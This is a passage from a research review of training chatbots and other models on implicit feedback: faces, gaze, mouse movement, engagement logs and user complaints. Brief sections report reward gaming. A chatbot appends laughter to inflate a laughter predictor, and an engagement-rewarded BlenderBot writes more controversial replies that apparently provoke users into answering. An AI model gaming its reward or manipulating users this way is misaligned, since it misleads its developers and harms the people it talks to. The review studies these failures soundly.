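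The three tests are fair evidence that spontaneous facial expressions carry usable information about good and bad events when people watch closely and have something at stake. They can't show how accurate a mapping from expressions to events could become. They also don't test Cowen's claim about scale, because the team did not measure how accuracy changed with the number of viewers.

The task was also easy. Choosing among six orderings takes less information than three yes-or-no answers provide, and the taxi could already plan a route once it had chosen an ordering. The team had trained the network only on moments when something had clearly gone well or badly. When they tried to predict subtler things from faces, such as whether the taxi's last move was the best available, the network did no better than always predicting the average. This is a bad sign for learning from reactions to conversation,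 where replies rarely lead to anything as clear as a crash.

### Mario in a science museum

*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) was a much larger study and used facial expressions that were partly deliberate. It collected usable data from 498 of 561 participating visitors to the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, who were aged 6 to 72. Each visitor spent up to fifteen minutes training a computer-controlled Mario, the video-game character, by pressing one key for good behaviour and another for bad.

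Mario learned through TAMER, a method Knox and Stone introduced in 2009. A TAMER agent learns to predict how its trainer would rate each action in each situation, and in this study it chose the action with the highest predicted rating. People need time to react, so TAMER divides the credit from each keypress among the preceding moments according to how likely each delay is. If there is a 60 per cent chance that the trainer was rating the latest jump and a 40 per cent chance that they were rating the step before it, the jump receives 0.6 of the credit and the step 0.4.

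The experimenters tried facial expressions because trainers using TAMER give plenty of feedback at first and then much less. They told some museum visitors that happy and sad expressions would train Mario along with keypresses, but only the keypresses did, because reading faces live in the museum was too difficult. Some visitors also saw a leaderboard that compared their Mario with those of family or friends training in the same room.

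Afterwards, Li and colleagues trained a network to predict from two seconds of video whether the visitor had pressed the good key or the bad one. They used about 207,000 keypresses and tested the network only on people who were not in its training data.

| What visitors experienced | Keypresses predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Keys only | 66% |
| Told to use their faces as well | 70% |
| Leaderboard | 73% |
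| Leaderboard, and told to use their faces | 78% |
| Random guessing | about 50% |

The experimenters then replayed the recorded training with the predicted keypresses in place of the real ones. In the first three groups, Mario learned only slightly better than from random feedback. In the fourth group, he scored around 10 points, compared with around 20 when every good or bad press was correct. Finishing a single level is worth 100 points, so he played badly in both cases. The replay was artificial because the visitors had been reacting to a Mario trained on their real keypresses.

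The visitors who only used keys came closest to giving implicit feedback with their faces, but their expressions were the hardest to interpret. Cui and colleagues got better results from spontaneous faces, but their taxi had six possibilities to choose from, while Mario had twelve possible actions at every step in a far more varied world. Asking people to use their faces did help, but it required some effort, which implicit feedback is supposed to avoid. The leaderboard helped at least as much without asking for any expressions. It may have worked like the poker chips in the taxi game, by making people care more about what happened, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for a train time has much less reason to react.

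### The dispute over reading emotion from faces

Many psychologists doubt that software or people can reliably tell what someone feels from their face. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues reviewed the evidence on facial expressions of anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. An expression reveals an emotion only if people usually make it when they feel that emotion (reliability) and rarely make it otherwise (specificity).

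An analysis by Duran and Fernández-Dols of 76 studies with 4,487 participants found that people made the expected face in only 22 per cent of emotional episodes on average, with a range of 11 to 35 per cent for single emotions. The strength of an expression correlated only weakly with the emotion (0.31). Posed faces matched the expected expressions better than spontaneous ones. This is a reason to think that a mapping trained on posed faces, such as those of visitors told to use their faces, would do worse on people who are not posing.

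Much less is known about specificity, because most studies don't report how often people make a face without feeling the emotion. Such faces can outnumber the ones that reflect the emotion. Suppose someone is angry for 100 minutes out of 2,000 and scowls in 35 of them. If the same person also scowls in 5 per cent of the other minutes, perhaps from concentration, that adds 95 scowls, and only 27 per cent of the total would mean anger. Smiles have the same problem. In one study of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 gave the kind of smile that psychologists associate with real happiness, and all 8 were interacting with other people when they did.

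Defenders of the basic emotion view hold that each emotion has a typical expression, which other influences then alter. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* lists their proposed influences, including social rules about what to show, efforts to control one's feelings, cultural accents and measurement errors. Some scientists, including Cowen, propose twenty or more distinct expressions. Barrett and colleagues reply that too few studies have measured spontaneous expressions of the additional emotions. The basic emotion view may be right about where expressions come from, but that would not help much in interpreting camera recordings, which capture faces after all these influences have acted on them.

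Better software has not settled the dispute. Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026) recalls that in 2005 a program rated the Mona Lisa 83 per cent happy and 9 per cent disgusted. In a 2026 article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Barrett and other scientists examined machine-learning studies from both sides. According to InternetUA's *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (2026), a Ukrainian news summary, they concluded that the models had only reproduced the assumptions and examples their designers gave them. The scientists suggest testing the same varied data under rival theories, with voice, words and context included.

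The criticism also applies to Hume's scores, since Hume's researchers chose the list of emotion words behind them.

### A reward need not name an emotion

Cui and colleagues can answer that their mapping goes from movements of the face and head to dollars won or lost, without identifying an emotion. The action units it starts from only describe movement, and Barrett and colleagues themselves say that the standard system for coding them does not specify what the movements express. They also say that facial movements carry information, though its meaning varies with the context. A mapping trained in one context can learn what a movement means there. The experimenters therefore did not have to assume that a smile meant a good outcome, and their recordings gave them reason not to assume it.

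Some researchers have used brain signals instead of facial expressions. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), a simulated robot arm learned to move objects around obstacles using a reward decoded from people's brain signals. It did much better than an arm trained with only a sparse reward, and about as well as one trained with a detailed reward. This system also didn't need to classify the person's emotion as annoyance or fear.

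The reply works against the objection that emotion labels are wrong, but variation in people's faces is still a problem. If one person frowns at a loss and another frowns in concentration, a mapping trained on both will be less accurate, whether it outputs "angry" or "−5". Viewers' expectations also change, so someone who has watched ten crashes may hardly react to the eleventh. *REACT* (2024), which presents two collections of human reactions to robots, reports preliminary evidence that the history of an interaction matters for interpreting people's reactions. The mapping in the taxi game used only a short window of video, with no record of earlier events.

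Facial reactions are also harder to measure outside the laboratory. Barrett and colleagues report that software for coding action units agreed with human experts more than 90 per cent of the time on well-lit, posed, front-facing pictures, but less than 83 per cent of the time on a large set of everyday images. Cui and colleagues filmed their seventeen viewers alone in a room with nothing to do but watch, and they acknowledge that in ordinary life people are usually busy with their own tasks.

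The reply also depends on having a correct reward to train on. The taxi game supplied one for every event, and the viewers knew within a second whether they had gained or lost money. Later researchers have used listeners' faces to train language models, but sentences have no known reward value. The labels have to come from another source, such as people's judgements of the answers, and the mapping can then be no better a guide to what people want than that source is.

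## Language models trained on a listener's face, gaze and mouse

*Learning via social awareness* (Jaques, McCleary and colleagues, 2018) reports an early experiment in training a generative model on people's facial expressions. The model was Sketch RNN, which draws simple objects stroke by stroke. To learn which expressions went with liking a drawing, the researchers first had seven people rate 30 sketches in front of a webcam, and used a facial-expression detector to score their reactions. Higher ratings correlated with contentment (0.58) and amusement (0.55), and lower ratings with concentration and sadness. The researchers then recorded the faces of 28 people looking at 334 sketches. One network learned to predict the viewer's expression from the 128 numbers that Sketch RNN turns into a drawing, and a second learned to adjust those numbers to improve the predicted expression.

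New viewers chose the adjusted sketches over the originals 2,843 times to 1,770, or about 62 per cent of the time, so in this case the separate test of preference matched the smiles. That is a good result from so few faces, especially since they were hard to interpret. People smiled at scribbles, at the idea of an AI drawing anything, and at themselves in the webcam window. The adjusted cats also had larger, smiling faces, which suggests one easy way to get a smile.

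### Dividing one rating among 160 turns

People react to a sketch within seconds, but they usually judge a conversation as a whole. *Global Reward to Local Rewards* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) used the listener's face to work out which parts of a conversation led to the overall rating. This is probably the published experiment closest to Cowen's proposal. The method is called GELI, for "global explicit" feedback (one deliberate rating of the whole conversation) and "local implicit" feedback (the listener's face after each turn).

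Their recordings came from CANDOR, a collection of 1,656 video calls between people, with an average length of 31 minutes and 159 turns. After each call, the participants rated how positive or negative they had felt. The team trained a reward model to give every turn a score, using only the text, so that the scores in a conversation add up to roughly the listener's rating:

$$R \approx \sum_{t} r(s_t,a_t)$$

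Here, R is the rating, a is what the speaker said at turn t, and s is the conversation up to that point. The sum leaves the division open, because many sets of scores have the same total. To narrow it down, the team ran a facial-emotion classifier on the listener's video and set a target of 1 for each turn that met with a happy face and 0 for every other turn. Training then minimised a weighted sum of two errors:

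$$L=\lambda\Big(R-\sum_t r_t\Big)^2+(1-\lambda)\,\overline{(f_t-r_t)^2}$$

The first error is the gap between the rating and the sum of the scores. The second is the average squared gap between each score and its facial target f, and λ sets the balance between the two errors.

Suppose Anna speaks four times in a short call and Ben rates the call 2.4 out of 4. He looks happy after her second and fourth turns.

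| Anna's turn | Ben's face | Equal division | Division guided by the face |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Where are you calling from?" | Neutral | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| "I once shared a lift there with a goat." | Happy | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| "Mhm." | Neutral | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| "It got out at the second floor." | Happy | 0.6 | 1.1 |

Both divisions add up to Ben's rating of 2.4, and the one on the right is the closest such division to the facial targets of 0, 1, 0 and 1. If Ben had rated the call 1.2, every score on the right would fall by 0.3, and the goat would still score one point more than "Mhm". A low rating for one call therefore isn't enough to tell that Ben was smiling out of politeness. Comparing many calls can help, because the reward model has to score similar remarks similarly. If a kind of joke appears mostly in calls with low ratings, its score drops.

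Adding up 160 scores at every training step takes a lot of computation, so the team used a shortcut called randomised return decomposition. It adds up the scores of a random sample of turns and scales up the total. With 32 of the 160 turns, for example, it multiplies the total by five.

The reward model learned from 500 conversations. The team then had Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, write replies at points in 600 other conversations, and used reinforcement learning to shift it towards replies that the reward model scored highly. All the facial reactions came from earlier recordings of people listening to other people, and no one was filmed reacting to Llama 2.

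### What the face added to the rating

To test the result, 300 paid crowd workers read conversation excerpts, each followed by several possible replies, and marked every reply that met a given criterion. The table shows how often they marked each kind of reply for five of the eight criteria.

| Criterion | Llama 2 before this training | Trained on rating only | Trained on face only | Trained on both | What the person really said |
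|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would make the user feel positive | 27% | 16% | 25% | 44% | 16% |
| Creates an emotional connection | 31% | 21% | 23% | 40% | 16% |
| Interesting | 24% | 18% | 19% | 38% | 17% |
| Would talk to it again | 28% | 11% | 26% | 42% | 17% |
| Makes sense | 80% | 69% | 90% | 81% | 85% |

Training on the rating alone made Llama 2 worse on all eight criteria. In one sample, a man had explained that he now talks to his psychiatrist by phone, and the reply began "Absolutely, I, like, totally get it, um, it's, uh". Lee and colleagues found that the reward model used in this training gave nearly every turn the same score, so the scores did little to distinguish better replies from worse ones. Adding the listener's facial expressions more than tripled the variance of the scores.

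Training the reward model on faces as well as ratings improved how it divided credit between turns, but did not help it predict how people would rate a conversation. Its typical error was 13.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 13.1 for the model trained on ratings alone and 15.7 for always guessing the average rating.

It is less clear that the signal had to come from a face, because the team did not combine the rating with any other turn-by-turn signal, such as the sentiment of the words. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025), a follow-up from the same group, came closer to testing this. The researchers gave the transcript and the rating to OpenAI's language model o3-mini and asked it to divide the rating among the speaker's turns. In a second version, they added written descriptions of the listener's smiles, nods, gaze and tone of voice.

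In a new test on CANDOR conversations, crowd workers said they would talk again to the version trained on words alone 20 per cent of the time, and to the version with descriptions 21 per cent of the time. The words-only version scored slightly higher for positive feelings. A language model can apparently guess from a transcript which remarks mattered, which replaces much of the information that GELI got from the face. The descriptions helped more in conversations about emotional support, where crowd workers would talk again to the version with descriptions 40 per cent of the time, against 31 per cent for the words-only version. The new test also included the original GELI model, whose lead over plain Llama 2 on positive feelings shrank from 18 percentage points to 4.

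The crowd workers' judgements are a weak measure of how a conversation partner would feel. The workers read single replies in transcripts and imagined the user's reaction. They gave real human replies some of the lowest marks, perhaps because transcribed speech is full of "uh huh" and "um". When Lee and colleagues had a second person mark the same set, the two agreed about 61 per cent of the time, which is close to the 62 per cent expected if each had ticked a random quarter of the replies. Averages over hundreds of judgements can still show a difference between models, but the size of GELI's advantage is uncertain.

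Another result suggests that a reward model working from text can predict only part of a listener's reaction, which limits what a chatbot trained on predicted smiles can learn. Lee and colleagues showed people an utterance and the conversation before it, without video, and asked whether it would make the listener feel positive. On a scale from 0 to 1, ratings averaged 0.61 for utterances that had met with a happy face and 0.52 for the others. The words seem to carry some information about the listener's reaction, but much of the reaction depends on the person, the delivery or chance.

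The team did not vary the number of conversations, so the experiment doesn't test Cowen's claim that learning from reactions scales. Each of the two language models trained this way came from a single training run.

### Mouse paths and webcam gaze

Many people would not want a camera on their face while they use a chatbot, but a website can record mouse activity without extra equipment. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) compared mouse activity with gaze estimated from a webcam. Its dataset, IFLLM, covers 1,336 questions that 59 paid online workers asked language models.

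Each worker chose topics they wanted to know more about and asked at least three questions on each. For 695 of the questions, two models answered side by side. About ten times a second, the website recorded the position of the mouse and an estimate of where the worker was looking. The worker had to mark the better answer before asking the next question, and the team trained the reward model to predict these preference labels.

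The team summarised each recording as a list of features, such as the time spent on each answer, the furthest point reached, and the average reading position in each twentieth of the session. They then trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. One tree might first check whether the worker spent longer on the left answer, then whether they reached the end of the right one.

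Chang and colleagues then used the predictions to train eight small language models, with up to four billion parameters, by direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO adjusts a model directly, without a reinforcement learning stage, so that the preferred answer in each pair becomes more probable and the other less so. GPT-4.1 mini, another language model, scored the models' answers to 300 new questions on a scale of 1 to 10, before and after this training.

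| Source of the preferences | Workers' choices predicted correctly | Average gain in score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the question and answers | 55% | 0.12 |
| Gaze and text length | 61% | 0.11 |
| Mouse and text length | 63% | 0.35 |
| Gaze, mouse and text length | 64% | 0.19 |
| The workers' own labels | – | 0.11 |

Guessing would be right half the time, so the text-only model barely beat chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no better when asked to pick the preferred answer (53 per cent). All the answers came from capable models, and workers who knew little about a topic had few obvious errors to guide their choice. The recordings contained information about the choice that the text did not.

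The 64 per cent figure is probably somewhat too high, because the team chose the fifty most useful features by fitting a forest to all the data, including the comparisons they later used for testing. A feature could therefore be kept because it matched the test choices by chance. Without this selection, the forest was right 61 per cent of the time, still clearly better than predictions from the text.

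Training on preferences predicted from mouse movements produced three times the gain of training on the workers' own labels, even though more than a third of the predictions were wrong. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the probability the forest gives with each prediction, because the version of DPO they used for predictions relies more on the confident ones. The workers' labels had no probabilities attached, so the researchers used ordinary DPO for those. Because both the signal and the training method changed, the comparison doesn't show that mouse movements are better than asking people for their preferences.

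Accuracy also did not reliably predict the improvement. Adding gaze data made the forest slightly more accurate but nearly halved the improvement. The team suspects that the forest fitted noise in the gaze data.

In a small check, human raters scored one of the eight models on its answers to 30 questions. Training on gaze and mouse data together raised its overall score by 0.38, while training on text-based predictions left it about the same (−0.05). The raters did not score the mouse-only version, so the only evidence for its larger gain is GPT-4.1 mini's scores.

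### Why attention is not approval

Gaze and mouse positions show which text someone is attending to. People linger on an answer they like, but also on one that is confusing, alarming or wrong. In this study, workers tended to spend more time on the answers they preferred, but they were reading to choose between two answers, so some of their attention came from the task of judging. Someone who just wants to know when a museum opens may read the right answer in two seconds and leave.

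The page layout also affected how workers read and moved the mouse. They read the left answer faster than the right one. With long answers, the mouse followed their eyes closely because they had to move it into the box to scroll, but with short answers the two were only weakly related. The mouse signal therefore partly reflects scrolling, and a different page design could weaken it.

Most chatbots show one answer at a time, which makes preferences harder to infer. When Chang and colleagues tried to predict a worker's 1-to-5 score for a single answer, the random forest explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in scores. Workers differed in how generously they scored, and they rarely changed their score within a session. Predicting whether a worker preferred the current answer to the previous one worked better, with 63 per cent accuracy.

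The forest needs a recording of someone reading the answer, so engineers would have to show people new answers for each round of training. This makes training more expensive but gives some protection against over-optimisation, because the language model can't generate thousands of drafts to find one that the forest scores too highly. The models in this study learned from a fixed stock of answers, and those trained on mouse data wrote answers about a tenth shorter than before. If engineers rewarded reading time directly, they would have to watch for answers getting longer.

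### Predicted gaze and brain signals

Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, predicted readers' gaze instead of recording it. Their method, GazeReward, uses models trained on earlier eye-tracking studies to estimate, for instance, how long people would look at each word of an answer. The reward model receives these estimates along with the text. The best version raised accuracy from 53 to 62 per cent on one set of human preferences and from 66 to 72 per cent on another.

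The gaze estimates for those answers are calculated from text the reward model already has, without tracking anyone's eyes, so they can't show what a particular user thought. They may help by adding general knowledge of how people read, which would be hard to learn from about 6,000 comparisons. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues did not train a chatbot with their reward model. *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling* (Galliamov, Titov and Pershin, 2025) uses predicted gaze in RLHF and reports faster training with equal or slightly better results.

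Brain recordings have given mixed results. *Cognitive Feedback* (2025) reports that preferences inferred from electrical brain activity worked about as well as explicit feedback for controlling the sentiment of text. But in *VLFEEDBACK-EEG*, which had 21 participants, adding brain signals to existing reward models did not improve them.

### Training on live reactions

As of December 2026, no public experiment has trained a language model on the live facial or vocal reactions of the people talking to it. When Hume AI launched its voice interface EVI in 2024, it said the system learns from users' reactions by "optimizing for happiness and satisfaction", but it reported no results in the announcement.

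Several recent projects use emotion in related ways but don't train a model on a live listener's reactions. In *Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting for Empathetic LLM Tutoring* (2026), Feng, Fleig and colleagues added information about a student's facial expression to an AI tutor's prompt. The tutor's replies became more empathetic, but the expressions were not used to train it, and the students were simulated. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) uses emotion as a reward (+1 for positive, 0 for neutral, −1 for negative), but the emotions come from a simulated user. In *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026), the emotion reward measures how closely the system's voice matches a human recording, not how a listener reacts.

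Simulated listeners make such training cheap, but they can have weaknesses that a person would not. *Comedic Fool's Gold* (2026) describes an attempt to train a chatbot to be funny, using a model's prediction of the audience's laughter as the reward. When the experimenters added laughter to the end of the chatbot's reply, the model predicted more laughter from the audience. They removed the chatbot's laughter before scoring, but laughter from its conversation partner earlier in the transcript also raised the prediction, whatever the chatbot said next, so they had to remove every speaker's laughter.

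## Chai Research and WildChat: whether more reaction data makes a better reward

Text chats provide far more reactions to learn from than filmed conversations or recorded mouse movements. Chat logs record whether the user wrote back, asked for another version of an answer or complained about it. Engineers can therefore train one reward model on ten thousand reactions and another on ten million, and compare the results. Chai Research ran this comparison on its app, where millions of people a day chat with AI friends, mentors and fictional characters.

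### How Chai turned chats into rewards

The chatbot in the tests was GPT-J, an open language model with six billion parameters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues explain that they trained it further on novels, because ordinary dialogue had made its replies bland. They then tried several rules for using the app's logs to label past replies as engaging (1) or not engaging (0).

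The continuation rule labels the last few replies in a conversation 0, on the assumption that they caused it to end, and labels the earlier replies 1. With a cut-off of two, a conversation with ten replies has eight labelled 1 and two labelled 0. The retry rule labels a reply 0 if the user pressed the button to regenerate it, and 1 otherwise. A third rule uses star ratings, which the app requests for 5 per cent of replies.

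The reward model was GPT-2, a much smaller language model trained to predict the label from the reply and the conversation before it. For each user message, GPT-J wrote four candidate replies, the reward model scored them, and the app showed the highest-scoring one. This method, best-of-n sampling with n set to four, did not change GPT-J itself.

The labels are crude. Pressing retry is a clear complaint, but many people who dislike a reply press nothing, and the rule counts them as satisfied. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe the reverse problem with clicks and copies, which give no definite sign of dislike. They add that some answers are more likely than others to draw any reaction. People copy recipes but rarely copy condolences, however well phrased. Their method sorts the training examples into four hidden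 groups to correct for both problems. Chai used the raw labels and relied on having a lot of them.

### What ten times the data bought

For each test, the company gave randomly chosen groups of users either plain GPT-J or GPT-J with the reward model, and compared the average length of their conversations over at least twelve hours. The reward models had learned from between 62,000 and 24 million replies. The gain in length roughly followed

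$$\text{gain (per cent)} = 11.4\,\log_{10} n - 50.3$$

where n is the number of replies in the training data. The formula gives a gain of 4 per cent for 62,000 replies, 16 per cent for 620,000 and 27 per cent for 6.2 million. With all 24 million, conversations were about 50 per cent longer, but some 14 points of this came from letting the reward model read more of each conversation. An undated blog post by Chai Research describes the same pattern over a wider range, from about 10,000 examples to about 60 million.

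The paper's abstract reports conversations up to 70 per cent longer, but the reward model's best result in the detailed tables is 51 per cent.

A straight line on a logarithmic scale means that each further step requires ten times as much data as the last. According to the blog post, Chai's app sent over 70 million replies a day. At that rate, collecting 240 million replies would take three and a half days and should add 11 points to the gain. The next 11 points would take over a month of traffic, and the 11 after that nearly a year. Making the reward model ten times larger added only 5 points, so collecting more data was more effective.

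Choosing among four drafts also puts little pressure on the reward. In Aouad and colleagues' experiments on preference labels, the distance from the original policy was

$$K=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

which comes to 0.64 for four candidates and about 8 for the 8,192 candidates they went up to. Over-optimisation usually appears after a policy has moved much further than Chai's selection moved it. The rising curve is therefore good evidence that the reward model got better at choosing among ordinary replies, but it can't show what would happen if reinforcement learning pushed GPT-J to invent replies that score highly.

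### Longer conversations and returning users

Chai cared most about the retention of new users at day 30. It used conversation length as a stand-in because a retention test takes a month and a bad model may drive people away in the meantime. The longest test, with thousands of new users in each group, compared the two measures. All figures are changes relative to GPT-J without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Replies retried | Retention at day 30 |
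|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not press retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The retention figures are relative. If 100 of 1,000 new users would otherwise have stayed, a 30 per cent gain means that 130 stayed. The advantage over plain GPT-J grew during the month, which suggests a lasting effect.

The reward models ranked differently on conversation length and retention. The model that predicted continued conversations made them much longer, but brought half the retention of the model that avoided retries, which barely lengthened them. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The difference in ranking still matters for interpreting the scaling curve, because Chai plotted only conversation length. Nobody has published a similar curve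 for retention, so it isn't known whether ten times the data also brings more people back.

Conversation length also depends on things that have little to do with reply quality. When Irvine and colleagues delayed every reply by one second, conversations became 3 per cent shorter. Non-paying users could send only 70 messages a day, and conversation lengths clustered at that limit. The team excluded conversations of more than 100 messages when calculating averages, because a few were so long that the average would not stabilise. About one in a thousand ran past 5,000 messages. Excluding them is statistically reasonable, but it removes the people most absorbed in the app, whose welfare should be checked first.

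### Replies that provoke an answer

Pang, Roller and colleagues at Meta and New York University tried similar labels in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), and also examined how the chatbot's behaviour changed. They used 3.1 million replies from BlenderBot, an experimental chatbot that Meta had opened to the public. They trained a classifier for each label, had BlenderBot write twenty candidate replies, and picked the one the classifier scored highest. Crowd workers then compared the chosen reply with BlenderBot's usual one. The lead in the table is the percentage of comparisons the chosen reply won minus the percentage it lost. A language model, GPT-3.5, judged whether replies were controversial or unfriendly, and it agreed with the researchers more than 90 per cent of the time.

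| What the reward predicted about the user's next message | Lead over usual replies | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward (usual replies) | – | 17% | 9% |
| There is one | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| It has at least 20 words | +12 | 17% | 12.5% |
| It is positive and has at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6% |
| It is joyful and has at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% |

Rewarding BlenderBot whenever the user answers is Chai's continuation rule with a cut-off of one. People liked the resulting replies no better than the usual ones, and more of the replies were controversial. Pang and colleagues suspect that the chatbot was provoking users into writing one more message. Rewarding long user answers produced the replies people liked most, but these were somewhat less friendly, since an angry user may write a tirade. Most of the rewards also made BlenderBot ask more questions,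 some of them off topic.

The percentages seem to come from about 200 replies per version, so a change from 9 to 12.5 per cent could be due to chance. The halving of controversial replies under the joy reward is harder to dismiss. It also lends some support to Cowen's preference for emotion over engagement, because training on how users felt avoided the hostility encouraged by training on whether they stayed. Pang and colleagues point out that a chatbot trained to avoid controversy may also avoid serious subjects, such as injustice or a user's bad day.

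They also tried to predict how many more messages the user would send in the rest of the conversation, but could not train a classifier that did this well. One would expect this because of the credit assignment problem: it is hard to tell how much a single response affects how long the user keeps talking.

### Complaints in ChatGPT logs

People who use a chatbot for work often say what is wrong with an answer because they want a better one. These complaints are still implicit feedback, but they carry far more information than a user closing the window. The main public source of such complaints is WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. Its creators offered users free access in exchange for the logs.

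Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, first had a language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages from these logs. About 82 per cent gave no clear opinion of the previous answer, 17 per cent were negative and 1 per cent were positive. For the full collection they used four useful grades, from worst to best: outright rejection, correction of an error, interested follow-up questions and explicit satisfaction. They discarded most of the neutral messages but kept about 12,000 that came close to praise on the same topic, which left 186,000 graded answers.

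The reward model learned the grades, numbered 1 to 4, by estimating three probabilities for each answer: that its grade is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The reward is

$$R = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3)$$

where y is the grade. If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6, somewhere between a corrected answer and one that drew an interested question. This method needs no pairs of answers, so it suits chat logs.

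Peng and colleagues compared their larger reward model, which has eight billion parameters, with eight conventional ones on standard tests. In most of the tests, a reward model must pick the better of two answers.

| Test | WildReward | Eight conventional reward models |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (mixed tasks) | 86.0 | 84.8 to 95.1 |
| RM-Bench, hard part (misleading style) | 69.7 | 42.1 to 62.8 |
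| PPE (human preferences) | 62.5 | 59.2 to 64.6 |
| PPE (correct answers) | 65.6 | 60.6 to 64.4 |
| JudgeBench (difficult answers) | 66.0 | 59.7 to 70.2 |

WildReward matched the conventional models overall and beat all of them in cases where a wrong answer looks impressive. Peng and colleagues sensibly suggest that this is because real users complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong. But they built WildReward on Qwen3, a newer language model than most of the conventional models use, and this may account for part of its lead. When they used WildReward to train Llama 3.1, that model's average score on six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 after training with a conventional reward model.

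The logs also contained a small number of complaints from users whose dangerous requests ChatGPT had correctly refused, and this feedback was very harmful to learn from. Peng and colleagues had a language model find these complaints and corrected 572 labels, about 0.3 per cent of the data. With the corrections, the smaller version of WildReward preferred a proper refusal 90.4 per cent of the time, compared with 28.5 per cent without them, but it was also more inclined to favour refusing harmless requests. More conversations would have contained more of the same complaints, so solving the problem required a judgement about which complaints were fair.

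### More people or more messages

A labelling company may employ a few dozen people for a project, while a popular chatbot has millions of users. Peng and colleagues tested whether data from more people makes a better reward model. They compared training sets of the same size, one drawn from ten times as many users as the other. At every size they tried, the set with more users produced the better reward model. Accuracy also generally rose with the amount of data.

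Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, likewise found that a chatbot trained on conversations from 1,268 users did better than one trained on about the same amount of data from 10 users. But ten people tend to ask about the same few things, so both experiments changed the variety of questions along with the variety of tastes. If the benefit comes from the questions, a company that buys preference labels can get it by giving its raters more varied questions.

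Jin and colleagues also used each person's history to learn what that person wants, in a method they call RLHI. A language model reads someone's past conversations and writes a summary, such as "prefers answers with numbers and evidence". The chatbot writes 64 answers to a new question from that user, and a reward model scores them using the summary. Training then favours the highest-scoring answer over the lowest-scoring one. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, 60 per cent preferred expert-level answers and 24 per cent preferred answers a beginner could follow. A single reward based on the average would keep disappointing the second group, a problem that scoring answers for each user avoids.

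OpenAI's o3 model rated RLHI's answers a better fit to the user than ChatGPT's original answers 61 per cent of the time, against 53 per cent for answers from similar training without the summaries. The test somewhat favours RLHI, because o3 also began by summarising the user's history. In a small check, ten people preferred RLHI's answers to the untrained model's about three-quarters of the time.

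A second version of RLHI learned from complaints by having the chatbot rewrite answers that users had objected to. Without filtering, the chatbot's score on real users' questions rose by only 2.5 points. It rose by 23.4 points when a conventional reward model first removed poor rewrites and weak prompts. Such a model is trained on preference labels, so most of the benefit from the complaints depended on labels that someone had already collected.

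### Mixed results from complaints and praise

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, were more sceptical about what can be learned from such logs. They read 109 conversations in full and found that more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. Praise was rare and often misplaced. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and some users praised the chatbot for breaking its own rules.

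They then compared ways of using the feedback to train small language models. The table shows the scores of one model, Vicuna-7B, after training on WildChat. MT-Bench has short questions, and WildBench has longer, more complicated ones.

| Training | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Favour praised answers, avoid criticised ones | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| Copy GPT-4o-mini's answers to random questions | 6.19 | 28.7 |
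| Copy its answers to questions that had drawn complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| Copy its answers written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using praise and criticism directly made little difference. Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint helped a lot on short questions but hurt on long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's questions already state exactly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess unspoken wishes follows the stated request less closely. On WildBench, answers to random questions were at least as useful as answers to questions that had drawn complaints. Much of the improvement therefore came from copying a stronger model, which requires no user feedback.

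*DRIFT* (2025), by Wang, Li and colleagues, pairs an answer that a user complained about with a better one written by the model being trained, rather than by a stronger model. The model is given the complaint when it writes the new answer. The team then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation. The method relies on dissatisfaction because users express it more often than satisfaction. Of 88,920 WildChat conversations, about 12 per cent contained a dissatisfied reaction and 5 per cent a satisfied one.

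Training on about 4,000 examples raised WildBench scores from 48.7 to 51.1 for a model with seven billion parameters and from 55.1 to 58.4 for one with fourteen billion. With all of the roughly 11,000 examples, the best scores were 51.7 and 58.3, so nearly three times as much data made almost no difference. This is weak evidence against scaling, because Chai's curve would also predict only a small gain from tripling the data. Still, the first few thousand complaints may provide most of the benefit this method can get.

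A rival method that used praised answers did much worse, falling to 37.9 for the smaller model. It trains the model to prefer ChatGPT's old praised answers to the model's own new ones, which may well be better, so the result is a poor test of whether praise is informative.

### How preference labels scale

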